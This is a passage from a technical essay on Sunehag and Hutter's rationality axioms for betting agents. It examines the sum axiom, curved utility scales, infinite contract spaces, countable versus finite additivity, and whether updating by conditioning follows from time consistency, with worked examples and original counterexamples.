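The man doesn't contradict himself. A bet on 5 together with an equal bet on 6 has the same payoffs as a single bet on "5 or 6", and he can value these two equally. But he denies that the pair is worth the sum of what each bet is worth alone. Similarly, an agent in the guessing game might accept (0.7, −0.3, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0.7, −0.3) but refuse their sum, (0.4, 0.4, −0.6), because it judges the combined bet as a whole. Armendt is right to set aside the more familiar idea that having made one bet may put us off making another, because the axioms concern verdicts that the agent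 holds at a single time.

The usual reply is that the rewards are utilities and not dollars. Suppose that getting a cab is worth 8 more to the man than taking the bus, that losing a spare dollar costs him 1, and that having to walk costs him 20. With the outcomes in the order 5, 6 and anything else, his options are:

| Option | Rewards | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on 5 | 8, −1, −1 | 0.5 |
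| Bet on 6 | −1, 8, −1 | 0.5 |
| Sum of the two contracts | 7, 7, −2 | 1 |
| Making both bets | 8, 8, −20 | −10.7 |

The man can refuse to make both bets and still obey the sum axiom. Making both bets adds their dollar payoffs but not their rewards, so it does not give him the sum of the two contracts.

The reply also covers some bets that interfere with each other. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* describes an agent who has already bought a high-stakes bet that she will buy no more bets today. She may then refuse any further bet, however good its odds, because buying it would lose her the first one, and that loss is part of the new bet's full reward. The same text describes a bet on a proposition that becomes false if the agent buys the bet. This can't happen in the guessing game, because the hidden program is fixed before the agent accepts any bet.

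But under this reply, the sum axiom concerns contracts that pay in utility, and real offers seldom do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that utilities are not objective commodities, and that the reply assumes, directly or indirectly, that they are additive.

Armendt defends sums by asking why anyone would still reject them once the payoffs are in units of value. The natural reason is that a compounded loss weighs more than its parts. But doubling a bet is adding it to itself, so a doubled loss should then also weigh more than twice as much. The critic would have to say that the odds an agent finds fair depend on the size of the stakes, even in units of value. Armendt considers this implausible as a claim about belief. Someone who expects a storm tomorrow will be more careful if a sailboat and a life are at stake than if they are only deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but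 they expect the storm just as strongly in both cases.

Armendt admits that this defence covers only cases where a package is worth less than its parts. His counterexample is a person who would pay more for one broad insurance policy than they would pay in total for two narrower policies sold separately. His only reply is that such cases don't seem common enough to spoil the model. He also admits that even theories that derive utilities from preferences are open to the charge that they assume additivity instead of demonstrating it. Richard Jeffrey, who proposed one of these theories, wrote that one of his axioms "is there because we need it".

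Sunehag and Hutter can justify adding rewards together more easily than someone defending a theory of human betting can, because their agents do reinforcement learning, where the aim is to collect as much total reward as possible. But an agent could add up its rewards correctly and still prefer a sure reward of 1 to an even chance of 0 or 3. Sunehag and Hutter exclude this agent only by assuming from the start that the numbers already include any dislike of risk.

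### Rewards on a curved scale

Recent work examines how the axioms change without that premise. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) describes a linear utility scale as "hard-wired" into the standard approaches to expected utility, and replaces it with a general one. Wheeler (2025), in *Function-coherent gambles*, traces the linearity to closure under sums and multiples, and writes that there is little case for it beyond mathematical convenience.

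Wheeler's replacement uses an increasing function u, with u(0) = 0, that converts payoffs into utilities. If the agent accepts f and g, it must also accept

h = u⁻¹(λu(f) + μu(g)).

We convert the payoffs, add them, and convert the result back. The converted acceptance set is a convex cone, so a separation argument like Sunehag and Hutter's applies. If the resulting weights are probabilities, the agent accepts f exactly when the expected value of u(f) is not negative.

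One of Wheeler's examples is u(x) = ln(1 + x), where x can be read as a gain or loss relative to the agent's wealth. If an agent with this u gives two outcomes a probability of 0.5 each, it refuses a bet that would win or lose half its wealth, whichever outcome the bet is on. To an observer who counts money, it seems to break the same axioms as the cautious agent that refuses both (1, −1) and (−1, 1). But in utilities, the other side of the bet loses 1/3 where the first side wins 1/2, and wins 1 where the first side loses 1/2. The agent accepts that contract.

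An observer who raises the price of a ticket in money will misread this agent's probabilities. If the ticket pays as much as the agent's whole wealth, the agent's switching point is about 0.38 for each outcome, so the two supposed probabilities sum to only 0.76. If the ticket pays a hundredth of its wealth, the switching point is about 0.499, because a curve is nearly straight over short distances. This is why many versions of the betting argument consider only stakes of moderate size. The theorem still holds for this agent, which does have probabilities, but the observer has used the wrong numbers as rewards.

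A second paper, Wheeler's *Function-Coherent Gambles with Non-Additive Sequential Dynamics* (2025), covers gains that compound. For example, an investment might gain 50% or lose 40% with equal probability in each period, an average gain of 5%. After two periods, $100 has become $225, $90, $90 or $36, each with equal probability. A steady 5% would have produced $110.25, and three of the four results are below that. Adding a gain of 50% to a loss of 40% gives +10%, but an investor who has both is down 10%. Wheeler therefore replaces the sum of two returns, f + g, with (1 + f)(1 + g) − 1. Taking logarithms turns the product back into a sum, and an agent with probabilities accepts an investment when its expected logarithmic return is not negative. For this investment it is about −0.053, so the agent refuses, although the expected gain in money is positive.

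In both papers, combined payoffs still add up on some scale, and we can recover the probabilities once we find that scale. A dislike of risk that comes from a curved scale is therefore no objection to probabilistic beliefs. But no curved scale gives a single set of probabilities to an agent that accepts only gambles that cannot lose. An increasing u with u(0) = 0 keeps gains as gains and losses as losses, so this agent satisfies all three axioms in *Function-coherent gambles* for every such u. Its acceptance set still fills only a quarter of the plane, which no single list of weights can describe. Wheeler states that a single weighting always exists, but the claim also needs completeness, which is not among his axioms.

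## Does the argument survive infinitely many computable sequences?

If the hidden program can be any program, a contract is an infinite list of rewards, r = (r₁, r₂, r₃, …), one for each program. In the finite case, a flat surface through the origin separates the accepted contracts from the rejected ones. This picture still makes sense for infinite lists, but the resulting beliefs depend on which lists the agent has to judge. Sunehag and Hutter study several collections of contracts, two of which matter most for the guessing game.

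### Shrinking contracts and bounded contracts

The smaller collection, c₀, contains the contracts whose rewards tend to 0 along the list of programs, such as (1, 1/2, 1/3, …). The larger collection, ℓ∞, contains every contract with bounded rewards, including the sure reward (1, 1, 1, …) and the next-bit reward. In both collections, two contracts are close if their rewards differ only slightly in every outcome.

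Expected reward is now a special case of a continuous linear functional, which is a rule f that gives each contract a value. The rule is linear if the value of a sum of contracts is the sum of their values, and multiplying a contract by λ multiplies its value by λ. It is continuous if contracts close together have values close together. For a linear rule, this means there is a constant C such that the size of f(r) is never more than C times the size of the largest reward or penalty in r. The contracts with value zero form the flat surface.

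On c₀, every continuous linear functional is a weighted sum. Let p_k be the value of the contract that pays 1 if the hidden program is Tk and 0 otherwise. By linearity, a contract that pays r_k if the program is Tk, for only the first n programs, is worth p₁r₁ + … + p_n r_n. Every contract in c₀ is close to one of this kind, because its rewards are all tiny beyond some point and can be replaced with 0. By continuity, its value is the infinite sum Σ p_k r_k. If no weight is negative, the weights also have a finite sum, because the contract that pays 1 for each of the first n programs is worth p₁ + … + p_n, which can't exceed C however large n is.

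Sunehag and Hutter apply their axioms to c₀ and conclude that non-negative weights with a finite sum describe the agent's decisions. Rescaling these weights to sum to one gives countably additive probabilities, which means that the probability that one of an infinite list of exclusive outcomes occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities.

On ℓ∞, we can't get from finite lists to infinite ones in this way. If we cut off the contract (1, 1, 1, …) after a billion programs, the shortened contract still differs from the original by 1 in every later outcome. A continuous linear functional on ℓ∞ can therefore contain a part that depends only on the rewards' long-run behavior. Sunehag and Hutter conclude that beliefs about bounded contracts may be only finitely additive, which means that probabilities add up over any finite list of exclusive outcomes but may not over an infinite list.

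Allowing still more contracts can restore countable additivity. The companion paper considers contracts whose rewards may grow along the list, as long as they grow more slowly than a chosen rate. The faster the rewards may grow, the faster the agent's probabilities p_k must fall. If the chosen rate is k, for example, Σ k p_k must be finite. Probabilities of 1/2^k meet this condition, but probabilities proportional to 1/k² would give the permitted contract with rewards k/ln(k + 1) an infinite expected reward.

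### An agent that ignores every finite stretch

Sunehag and Hutter use Banach limits to show what can go wrong on bounded contracts. If the rewards in a contract converge, let its value be their limit. The Hahn–Banach theorem lets us extend this rule to all bounded contracts while keeping it linear and continuous. One such extension starts from long-run averages where they exist, so that (1, 0, 1, 0, …) is worth 1/2.

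An agent that values contracts by a Banach limit accepts a contract that loses a million if the hidden program is among the first billion and pays a thousandth otherwise, because the contract's rewards converge to a thousandth. For every k, a contract that pays 1 if the hidden program is Tk is worth 0 to this agent, but a sure reward of 1 is worth 1. So the agent gives each program probability zero, even though it is certain that some program is running.

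In Sunehag and Hutter's version of the example, the agent accepts every contract whose value is zero or more. This rule violates their own sure-gains axiom, because the agent accepts the contract (−1, −1/2, −1/3, …), which loses whatever the hidden program is. The contract's rewards tend to 0, so the agent values it at 0. The example therefore needs a better rule for ties, which the next subsection gives.

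An agent can also value contracts partly by ordinary weights and partly by their long-run rewards. Suppose an agent gives T1, T2, T3, … the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, and values a contract at half its expected reward under these weights plus half its Banach limit. The Banach limit of a shrinking contract is always 0, so on these contracts the agent makes the same decisions as one that uses the weights alone. An observer who offers only shrinking contracts will find that T1 counts twice as much as T2, four times as much as T3, and so on, and will conclude that the agent's probability for T1 is 1/2. But a ticket on T1 bought at price q is the bounded contract (1 − q, −q, −q, …), which the agent values at 1/4 − q, so it stops buying when the price reaches 1/4.

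The mistake arises because c₀ doesn't contain the sure reward, so the observer can compare the weights with each other but not with the value of that reward. So countable additivity on c₀ comes partly from the choice of contracts. Contracts whose rewards shrink toward zero along the list can't reveal beliefs about its far end, because they offer almost nothing there.

### A gap in the proof

Sunehag and Hutter prove the infinite theorem the same way as the finite one. The interior of Z consists of the contracts the agent would still accept after any sufficiently small change in the rewards. They show that the interiors of Z and −Z don't overlap, and separate them with the Hahn–Banach theorem. This works with three outcomes because Z has an interior, which contains (1, 1, 1), for instance, since small changes leave all three rewards positive.

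In c₀, the sure-gains axiom doesn't give Z an interior. The rewards of a shrinking contract eventually fall below any margin ε, so a change of ε can always make one of them negative. The separation argument fails if Z has no interior. The proof in Sunehag and Hutter's 2015 paper contains the same step.

The theorem on c₀ remains true as worded, but only because it allows all the weights to be zero. Those weights give every contract a value of zero, so the theorem places no restriction on the agent. The important question is whether some agent satisfies all the axioms but fits only the all-zero weights. The counterexample and repair below are original checks, not published results.

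The counterexample is a variant of the majority rule, which failed because contracts can each win in most outcomes while their sum loses. A non-principal ultrafilter is a way of calling some sets of programs "large" that avoids this problem. It has four properties:

- For every set of programs, either the set or its complement is large, but not both.
- The programs that two large sets have in common form a large set.
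- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- No finite set is large.

The axiom of choice guarantees that such ultrafilters exist but gives no method for constructing one. In each one, for example, either the even-numbered or the odd-numbered programs form a large set, but the four properties don't determine which.

Now let the agent accept a contract r in c₀ exactly when the programs with r_k ≥ 0 form a large set. It satisfies all the axioms:

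1. Completeness and symmetry: if the programs with r_k ≥ 0 don't form a large set, then those with r_k < 0 do, so the agent accepts −r and rejects r.
2. Closure: if the agent accepts r and s, then the programs where neither contract loses form a large set. On that set no non-negative combination of r and s loses either.
3. Sure gains: if a contract never loses, the set in question contains every program, so it is large. If a contract always loses, the set is empty, so it is not large.

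Suppose that weights p_k describe this agent and that one of them, p_j, is positive. Consider a contract that gives a reward of −1 if the hidden program is Tj and 0 otherwise. The agent accepts it because the set of programs other than Tj, where it loses nothing, is large. But the contract's expected reward is −p_j, which is negative, so every weight must be zero.

The stricter sure-gains axiom from the finite case doesn't solve the problem. It forbids accepting a contract that can lose and can't win, but a slightly changed agent can satisfy it. If the programs with a reward of exactly 0 form a large set, this agent decides by the expected reward under the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Otherwise it decides as before. It accepts a contract that costs 1 for Tj and pays d/k for every other program Tk, however small d is. But for small enough d, any weights with p_j above zero would give the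 contract a negative expected reward.

On bounded contracts, the original rule can be described by giving each contract a value: the number L such that, for every margin ε, the programs whose rewards lie within ε of L form a large set. This value is a Banach limit, because it equals the ordinary limit whenever there is one. The ultrafilter rule also settles ties correctly, since it refuses (−1, −1/2, −1/3, …). The agent does have beliefs, but they all concern the far end of the list, so they do not affect the weights on c₀.

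### Repairing the theorem

The continuity axiom, which requires an agent to accept any limit of contracts it accepts, excludes this agent. For every n, this agent accepts the contract whose payoff for the kth program is −1/k when k ≤ n and 1/k when k > n. As n grows, these contracts approach (−1, −1/2, −1/3, …), which the agent refuses.

With the continuity axiom, the theorem on c₀ holds for weights that are not all zero. The proof uses Baire's theorem, which implies that a space like c₀ can't be the union of countably many closed sets with empty interiors. Completeness and symmetry ensure that Z and −Z together cover c₀, and continuity makes both sets closed, meaning that each contains the limits of its own convergent sequences. At least one of them therefore has a nonempty interior, and so does the other, because it is the mirror image. The Hahn–Banach step then works as Sunehag and Hutter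 intended.

A direct argument also works because there are only two sets. If Z had no interior, every contract would be a limit of contracts outside Z. Those contracts all lie in −Z, which is closed, so −Z would contain every contract. Its mirror image Z would then contain every contract too, including the sure losses.

The theorem also holds under a weaker condition than continuity. It is enough that the agent accepts some contract and every other contract in c₀ whose rewards all lie within some fixed ε > 0 of that contract's. Z then has a nonempty interior. The condition is also necessary, since an agent with ordinary weights accepts any contract with positive expected reward, and a small enough change to the rewards leaves the expected reward positive. Unlike continuity, it doesn't require the agent to accept every tie.

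The theorem holds unchanged for bounded contracts. Any contract whose rewards all lie within 1/2 of the sure reward (1, 1, 1, …) gives a reward of at least 1/2 in every outcome, so the sure-gains axiom requires the agent to accept it. That axiom alone therefore ensures that Z has a nonempty interior.

### Infinitesimal weights

Continuity is also unnecessary if probabilities don't have to be real numbers. In *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, Pedersen and Alexander (2025) start from rewards on a fixed linear scale, as Sunehag and Hutter do. They call an agent's preferences coherent if no finite set of exchanges it is willing to make adds up to a sure loss, and if any such set that includes an exchange it strictly prefers adds up to a gain in at least one outcome. They prove that complete preferences over a suitable space of contracts are coherent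 exactly when the agent maximises expected reward in some number system that extends the real numbers.

These systems can contain infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. Pedersen and Alexander build their numbers as power series such as 3 − 100ε + 7ε², where ε is an infinitesimal. A number has the same sign as its first non-zero coefficient, so 3 − 100ε and ε − 1,000ε² are both positive.

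A simple example is the earlier agent that uses outcome 2 only to break ties. Real probabilities of 1 and 0 don't explain how it breaks them, but probabilities of 1 − ε and ε, where ε is infinitesimal, explain every decision. The agent accepts the contract (0.1, −1) because it is worth 0.1 − 1.1ε, which is positive, and refuses (0, −1) because it is worth −ε.

The ultrafilter agent with the tie-breaking rule also fits this scheme once we let it judge all bounded contracts. It gives every program a positive but infinitesimal probability. The theorem therefore fails on c₀ only because it requires real-valued weights, and the agent still maximises expected reward in the wider sense.

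The wider sense permits some strange beliefs. Pedersen and Alexander show that any complete ranking of single outcomes by probability is coherent. An agent could hold that T2 is more probable than T1, T3 more probable than T2, and so on forever. Real-valued probabilities can't represent this ranking, because infinitely many programs would each be at least as probable as T2, and their total would exceed 1. In another of their examples, the set of outcomes is so large that the agent needs more distinct probabilities than there are real numbers.

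### When do bounded contracts give ordinary weights?

To cover the next-bit reward over the full list of programs, we need to know which agents on ℓ∞ have countably additive beliefs. Sunehag and Hutter propose a condition on the agent's decisions. For a bounded contract x, let x^j be the same contract with every reward after Tj replaced by 0. They call an agent monotone if, for each x, it makes the same decision on x^j as on x for all large enough j. They state that a monotone agent has ordinary weights.

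An original check shows that this condition is too strong as they write it. Take an agent with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and offer it the contract (−0.5, 1.5, −1.5, 1.5, −1.5, …). The expected reward is

−0.25 + 1.5 × (1/4 − 1/8 + 1/16 − …) = −0.25 + 1.5 × 1/6 = 0.

If we cut off the contract after one, two, three or four programs, the expected reward is −0.25, 0.125, −0.0625 or 0.03125, respectively. The sign keeps alternating, so the agent refuses the first shortened contract, accepts the second, and continues to alternate without settling. The agent isn't monotone, although its beliefs are countably additive.

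The same happens to every agent that gives positive probability to infinitely many programs. For any such agent, we can choose bounded rewards that move the running total back and forth across zero in shrinking steps. An agent can be monotone only if it is certain the hidden program belongs to some finite set. The condition therefore excludes the agents that Sunehag and Hutter want to describe, including those that use Solomonoff's weights. Their 2015 paper has the same definition.

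Their companion paper also gives a condition that works. If the value of x^j approaches the value of x for every bounded contract x, then the value is a weighted sum Σ p_k x_k. In the example, the values −0.25, 0.125, −0.0625, … do approach 0, which is the value of the whole contract. In terms of behaviour, the most an agent would pay for a shortened contract must approach the most it would pay for the full one. An agent that uses a Banach limit fails this condition because it would pay up to 1 for (1, 1, 1, …) but nothing for the same contract cut off after any finite number of programs.

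The limit condition doesn't follow from the original axioms, so it has to be added as an assumption. Savage's axioms need a similar addition. Sunehag and Hutter note that Savage's axioms alone yield only finite additivity, and that Kenneth Arrow obtained countable additivity in 1970 by adding an assumption called monotone continuity.

### The infinite lottery

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought that rationality doesn't require countable additivity. His example was a lottery in which one natural number wins and every number has the same chance. The equivalent in the guessing game is an agent that considers all programs equally likely. If every number had the same positive probability, enough of them together would have a probability above 1, so each must have probability 0, even though some number is certain to win. Finite additivity permits this, but countable additivity would require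 the zeros to sum to 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Savage agreed with de Finetti, and adds that an even distribution seems at least acceptable when there is no reason to favour some possibilities over others. According to Howson's *De finetti, countable additivity, consistency and coherence* (2008), de Finetti rejected countable additivity because it conflicted with intuitive principles about what a genuine requirement of consistency can cover. He often called such requirements logical. On this view, a rule that forbids an even distribution over programs is a substantive claim about programs that consistency alone can't support.

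The main opposing argument uses bets. Suppose the agent sells a ticket on each number k that pays the buyer 1 if k wins. The agent values each ticket at 0, so it is glad to sell the ticket on k for 1/3^k. Its total income is 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2. Whichever number wins, it must pay out 1, so it is certain to lose 1/2.

By its own reckoning, the agent makes a small profit on each ticket. Easwaran, in *Why Countable Additivity?*, examines an earlier version of the argument by Jon Williamson, in which the agent trades at exactly fair prices. If that version worked, it would also show that probabilities must add up over collections too large to list. An agent then couldn't believe that a coin is fair and will be tossed forever, since each infinite sequence of tosses would have probability 0 and yet one of them must occur. Easwaran, following Brian Skyrms, assumes only that agents accept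 bets at better than fair prices. The extra payments on a countable list of bets can have as small a total as we like, but uncountably many positive payments always have an infinite total, which prevents the sure loss. The argument therefore supports only countable additivity.

Sunehag and Hutter's axioms don't settle the matter, because their closure axiom covers only finite sums. After selling any finite number of tickets, the agent still keeps its income if a later number wins. The betting argument also has to assume that an agent should be held to infinitely many bets at once. One objection, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that nobody could make and settle infinitely many bets, so the loss is purely theoretical.

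In 1999, the philosopher Vann McGee raised a more damaging objection by constructing an infinite series of bets that guarantees a loss even for an agent with countably additive beliefs. Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the bets, which concern when a fair coin first lands tails.

| First tails | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Total of all bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
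| Toss 2 | −1 | 12 | −12 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 3 | −1 | 0 | 32 | −32 | −1 |
| Never | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Each bet has an expected reward of 1. The first wins 3 or loses 1 with equal probability, and the second wins 12 with probability 1/4 and loses 4 with probability 1/2. But the agent loses any winnings from one bet on the next, so it always loses 1 overall. Richard Pettigrew concludes that losing to an infinite series of bets can't be a sign of irrationality, since belief in a fair coin is surely rational.

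Lopez-Wild replies that McGee's stakes grow without limit, and cites a theorem from the statistician David Freedman's lecture notes. Freedman allows an infinite series of bets only if the running totals stay within fixed bounds in every outcome. Under this restriction, only agents with countably additive beliefs avoid a sure loss. McGee's bets violate the restriction, but the lottery tickets satisfy it because the running total never goes above 1/2 or below −1.

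Lopez-Wild defends this kind of restriction by arguing that an agent can't plan rationally unless the expected value of the running total approaches that of the whole series. With McGee's bets, the running total has an expected value of n after n bets, but the whole series is a sure loss of 1. The lottery tickets have the same defect by the seller's own probabilities. Their expected running totals are 1/3, 4/9, 13/27 and so on, rising towards 1/2, but the whole series is a sure loss of 1/2. A follower of de Finetti can therefore reject the lottery bets for the same reason Lopez-Wild gives for rejecting McGee's. Freedman's restriction distinguishes the two series, but it has to be defended in some other way.

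Easwaran's second argument doesn't involve betting. It compares de Finetti's lottery with one in which a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the number of tosses is the winning number. The number n then has probability 1/2^n, so every number has a better chance than in de Finetti's lottery. If both lotteries were possible, every ticket holder would prefer the coin lottery, even though each lottery has exactly one winner. Easwaran considers this absurd and concludes that de Finetti's probabilities are not really probabilities. Alexander Pruss had used the same comparison against infinitesimal probabilities, which are also smaller than 1/2^n for every n, so the argument also counts against the ultrafilter agent.

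For countable lists, Easwaran's principle excludes exactly the beliefs that break countable additivity. If an agent's probabilities for the items sum to less than 1, we can raise every one of them until the total is 1, which is impossible if they already sum to 1. A defender of de Finetti can reject the principle along with countable additivity, but then has to explain how every ticket in a lottery could become more likely to win at once.

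Finite additivity also causes problems when the agent learns. In *Beyond finite additivity*, Howson (2024) credits Lester Dubins with showing that rejecting countable additivity has a strongly paradoxical consequence. In a standard example, a fair coin decides whether the winning number comes from the coin lottery or from de Finetti's, and the agent sees only the number. If the number is 7, the probability that it came from the coin lottery is 1/2 × 1/128 = 1/256, and the probability that it came from de Finetti's is 0. After conditioning on the 7, the agent is certain that it was the coin lottery. The same is true of every other number, so the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 for de Finetti's lottery while knowing that this will fall to 0 whatever number it sees.

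Howson points out that a rule much weaker than countable additivity is enough to block Dubins's paradox. *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* (2014) instead defends de Finetti's view and concludes from a lottery paradox that we should give up conditioning. Sunehag and Hutter can't give it up, because conditioning is part of the theory they want to derive.

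## How must beliefs change as the sequence is revealed?

The rationality axioms concern the verdicts an agent holds at one time. An agent could satisfy them before the first bit, replace its probabilities with random new ones for the programs that still fit after the bit arrives, and satisfy the axioms again. To derive Solomonoff induction, Sunehag and Hutter also need the agent to update by conditioning, which means dropping the programs that a new bit rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

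### Four programs, bit by bit

Suppose there are only four possible programs, which print 0000, 0101, 0110 and 1111. The agent starts by giving them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, respectively. It predicts each bit in turn, earning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. The hidden program prints 0101.

| Program's output | At the start | After 0 | After 01 | After 010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1/2 | 4/7 | 0 | 0 |
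| 0101 | 1/4 | 2/7 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 0110 | 1/8 | 1/7 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1111 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability that the next bit is 0 | 7/8 | 4/7 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first bit, 0, rules out 1111. The remaining probabilities add up to 7/8, so the agent divides each of them by 7/8. It then predicts a second 0, but the next bit is 1. This rules out the program the agent thought most likely and leaves two programs, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The agent predicts the last two bits correctly.

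Conditioning never changes the ratio between the probabilities of two programs that both match the observed bits. The program that prints 0101 starts out twice as probable as the one that prints 0110, and it is still twice as probable after the agent sees 01. This is a simple case of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and then rescales. Each program has only one output, so the probability of the evidence under it is either 1 or 0. The result is the same whether the bits arrive separately or together. If the agent sees 01 all at once, it divides 1/4 and 1/8 by 3/8 and gets 2/3 and 1/3 again.

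### Contracts that are called off

The agent's verdicts at the start already contain the numbers 2/3 and 1/3. To find them, an observer can offer a contract that pays nothing, in either direction, unless the first two bits are 01. If they are, the agent pays q for a ticket worth 1 if the output is 0101. With the four outputs in the order of the table, the contract is (0, 1 − q, −q, 0), and its expected reward is

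1/4 × (1 − q) − 1/8 × q = 1/4 − 3q/8.

The agent accepts as long as q is below 2/3.

Sunehag and Hutter define conditional decisions in this way in their companion paper. In their example of two horse races, once the first result is known, a bet on the second race counts as a bet on both that pays nothing for any other result of the first. The expected reward of such a contract is a sum over the outcomes that satisfy the condition. Dividing the sum by the probability of the condition doesn't change its sign, so the agent decides as if each of those outcomes had the probability

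Pr(outcome given condition) = Pr(outcome and condition) / Pr(condition).

If the condition has probability zero, the formula breaks down and every such contract is a tie.

The agent holds all the verdicts described so far before it sees the first bit, and they don't determine what it will do after seeing 01. It might accept the called-off contract at a price of 0.6 now, but refuse an ordinary ticket on 0101 at 0.6 once the two bits have arrived, because it then gives each of the two remaining programs a probability of 1/2. Its verdicts satisfy the axioms at both times. In the companion paper, Sunehag and Hutter define an informed agent as one that keeps to its earlier conditional verdicts, but this definition of learning gives no reason to learn that way.

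### Time consistency

*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, by Sunehag and Hutter, connects the agent's choices before and after a bit is revealed with the principle of time consistency, stated formally in Definition 14. Suppose that the agent faces a reward table for the next h + 1 bits and names a string, and that the next bit matches the first bit of that string. Removing every row and column whose string begins with the other bit leaves a smaller table. Faced with this table, the agent must name the rest of the same string.

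Sunehag and Hutter's Theorem 15 is meant to show that a time-consistent agent must update its beliefs by conditioning. Let ρ(x) be the agent's starting weight for outputs that begin with x. If the agent at first chooses strings by expected reward under ρ, and is time-consistent, then after seeing x it chooses by expected reward under the weights ρ(xy)/ρ(x) for each continuation y. In a proof of a few lines, Sunehag and Hutter argue that if the agent's new beliefs were different, the relative probability of two strings that are both still possible would have changed, which "obviously contradicts time-consistency". So the ratios stay fixed, and the agent only has to remove the ruled-out strings and rescale the remaining weights.

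It is worth testing the definition on a small case. The test and the repair that follows it are original checks, not published results. Take the four two-bit strings, all equally likely, and this table:

| Guess | 00 is true | 01 is true | 10 is true | 11 is true | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

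The agent names 00, and the first bit turns out to be 0, so it can no longer win the prize of 100. An agent that conditions now gives 00 and 01 a probability of 1/2 each, so 00 has an expected reward of 0 and 01 has an expected reward of 0.5. It rightly switches to 01. But Definition 14, as written, forbids conditioning, because it requires the agent to stay with 00 when the first bit agrees with that choice.

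No agent with these starting beliefs can obey it and still have probabilistic beliefs after the first bit. Staying with 00 when only 01 can pay makes sense only if the agent now gives 01 a probability of zero. A second table, with 00 and 01 swapped, would also force it to give 00 a probability of zero, but one of the two must be true, so their probabilities can't both be zero. Similar tables with a large enough prize lead to the same contradiction for any agent that thinks both values of the next bit are possible. Theorem 15 therefore holds for these agents only because none of them can meet its conditions.

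The problem also arises with ordinary prizes. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each correct bit and assigns probability 0.2 to 00, 0.35 to 01 and 0.45 to 10. The first bit is 0 with probability 0.55 and the second is 0 with probability 0.65, so the agent guesses 00. But if the first bit turns out to be 0, the second is 1 with probability 0.35/0.55, or about 0.64, and the agent should switch to 01.

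### Repairing the definition

In both examples, the agent's first choice depends partly on rewards in outcomes that the new bit rules out. Called-off contracts have no such rewards. We can therefore limit the time-consistency requirement to tables that give zero reward for every guess if the next bit differs from the one the agent goes on to see. This exempts the table with the prize of 100, because the prize is in an outcome that begins with 1.

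An agent that updates by conditioning meets this weaker requirement, except possibly in ties. In a called-off table, each row's expected reward is the probability of the observed bit times the row's expected reward after conditioning on that bit. That probability is the same for every row, so conditioning doesn't change their order.

The weaker requirement is also strong enough for the theorem. In the example with four programs, 0101 has probability 2/7 after the first 0, and 0110 has probability 1/7. Suppose the agent receives 2 for correctly naming 0101, 3 for correctly naming 0110, and nothing otherwise. The expected rewards are 4/7 and 3/7, so it names 0101. The next bit is a 1. If the agent now gave each of these two programs a probability of 1/2, the expected rewards would be 1 and 1.5, and it would change its guess to 0110, which the requirement forbids. Whenever an agent changes the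 ratio between the probabilities of two surviving strings, a pair of prizes whose ratio lies between the old value and the new one would make it violate the requirement in the same way. The ratios must therefore stay fixed, and since the probabilities sum to one, the agent must update them by conditioning.

This version is easier to defend than the original because a new bit removes only outcomes in which the agent had nothing to gain or lose. It still assumes that the agent's judgments before and after seeing the bit should be consistent with each other, and an agent that sees no need for this consistency can reject the assumption.

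### Bets before and after the evidence

A well-known argument tries to show what such an agent has to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits it to the philosopher David Lewis, though Paul Teller was the first to report it, in 1973. Suppose that an agent starts with the four-program probabilities, but plans to give 0101 and 0110 a probability of 1/2 each if the first two bits are 01. A bookmaker offers three bets, with stakes that avoid fractions:

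- Before the first bit, the agent buys a ticket worth 48 if the output is 0101. It pays 32, which the bookmaker returns if the first two bits are not 01.
- Also before the first bit, the agent pays 3 for a ticket worth 8 if the first two bits are 01.
- If the first two bits are 01, the agent then sells the bookmaker a ticket worth 48 on 0101, for 24.

Each bet is fair by the agent's probabilities at the time. The price of 32 is 2/3 of 48, the price of 3 is 3/8 of 8, and the price of 24 is half of 48.

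| Bet | Does not begin with 01 | 0101 | 0110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called-off ticket at 32 | 0 | 16 | −32 |
| Ticket on 01 at 3 | −3 | 5 | 5 |
| Later sale at 24 | 0 | −24 | 24 |
| Total | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The bookmaker sells a ticket for 32 and buys it back for 24, making a profit of 8 whenever the sequence begins with 01. With the second bet, he gives up part of that profit in return for a payment of 3 in the other cases. If the agent planned to go above 2/3 instead, the bookmaker would take the opposite side of each bet. Even if he improved each of the three bets by 0.5 in the agent's favour, making the agent keen to accept them, the agent would still lose at least 1.5. Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that an agent that conditions is safe from such schemes.

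The scheme works only if the possible pieces of evidence don't overlap. Dmitri Gallow showed that even conditioning can lead to a sure loss when they do. Suppose 00, 01 and 11 are equally likely, and a friend will truthfully tell the agent either "the first bit is 0" or "the second bit is 1". If the agent conditions on what he says, its probability for 01 rises from 1/3 to 1/2 in either case. It would therefore sell a ticket on 01 for 1/3 and later buy it back for 1/2. The agent should have conditioned on the fact that the friend chose this statement. If he picks at random when both are true, the probability stays at 1/3. In the guessing game, the evidence can't overlap in this way, because the bits come in a fixed order and each is either 0 or 1.

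### Must the agent have a plan?

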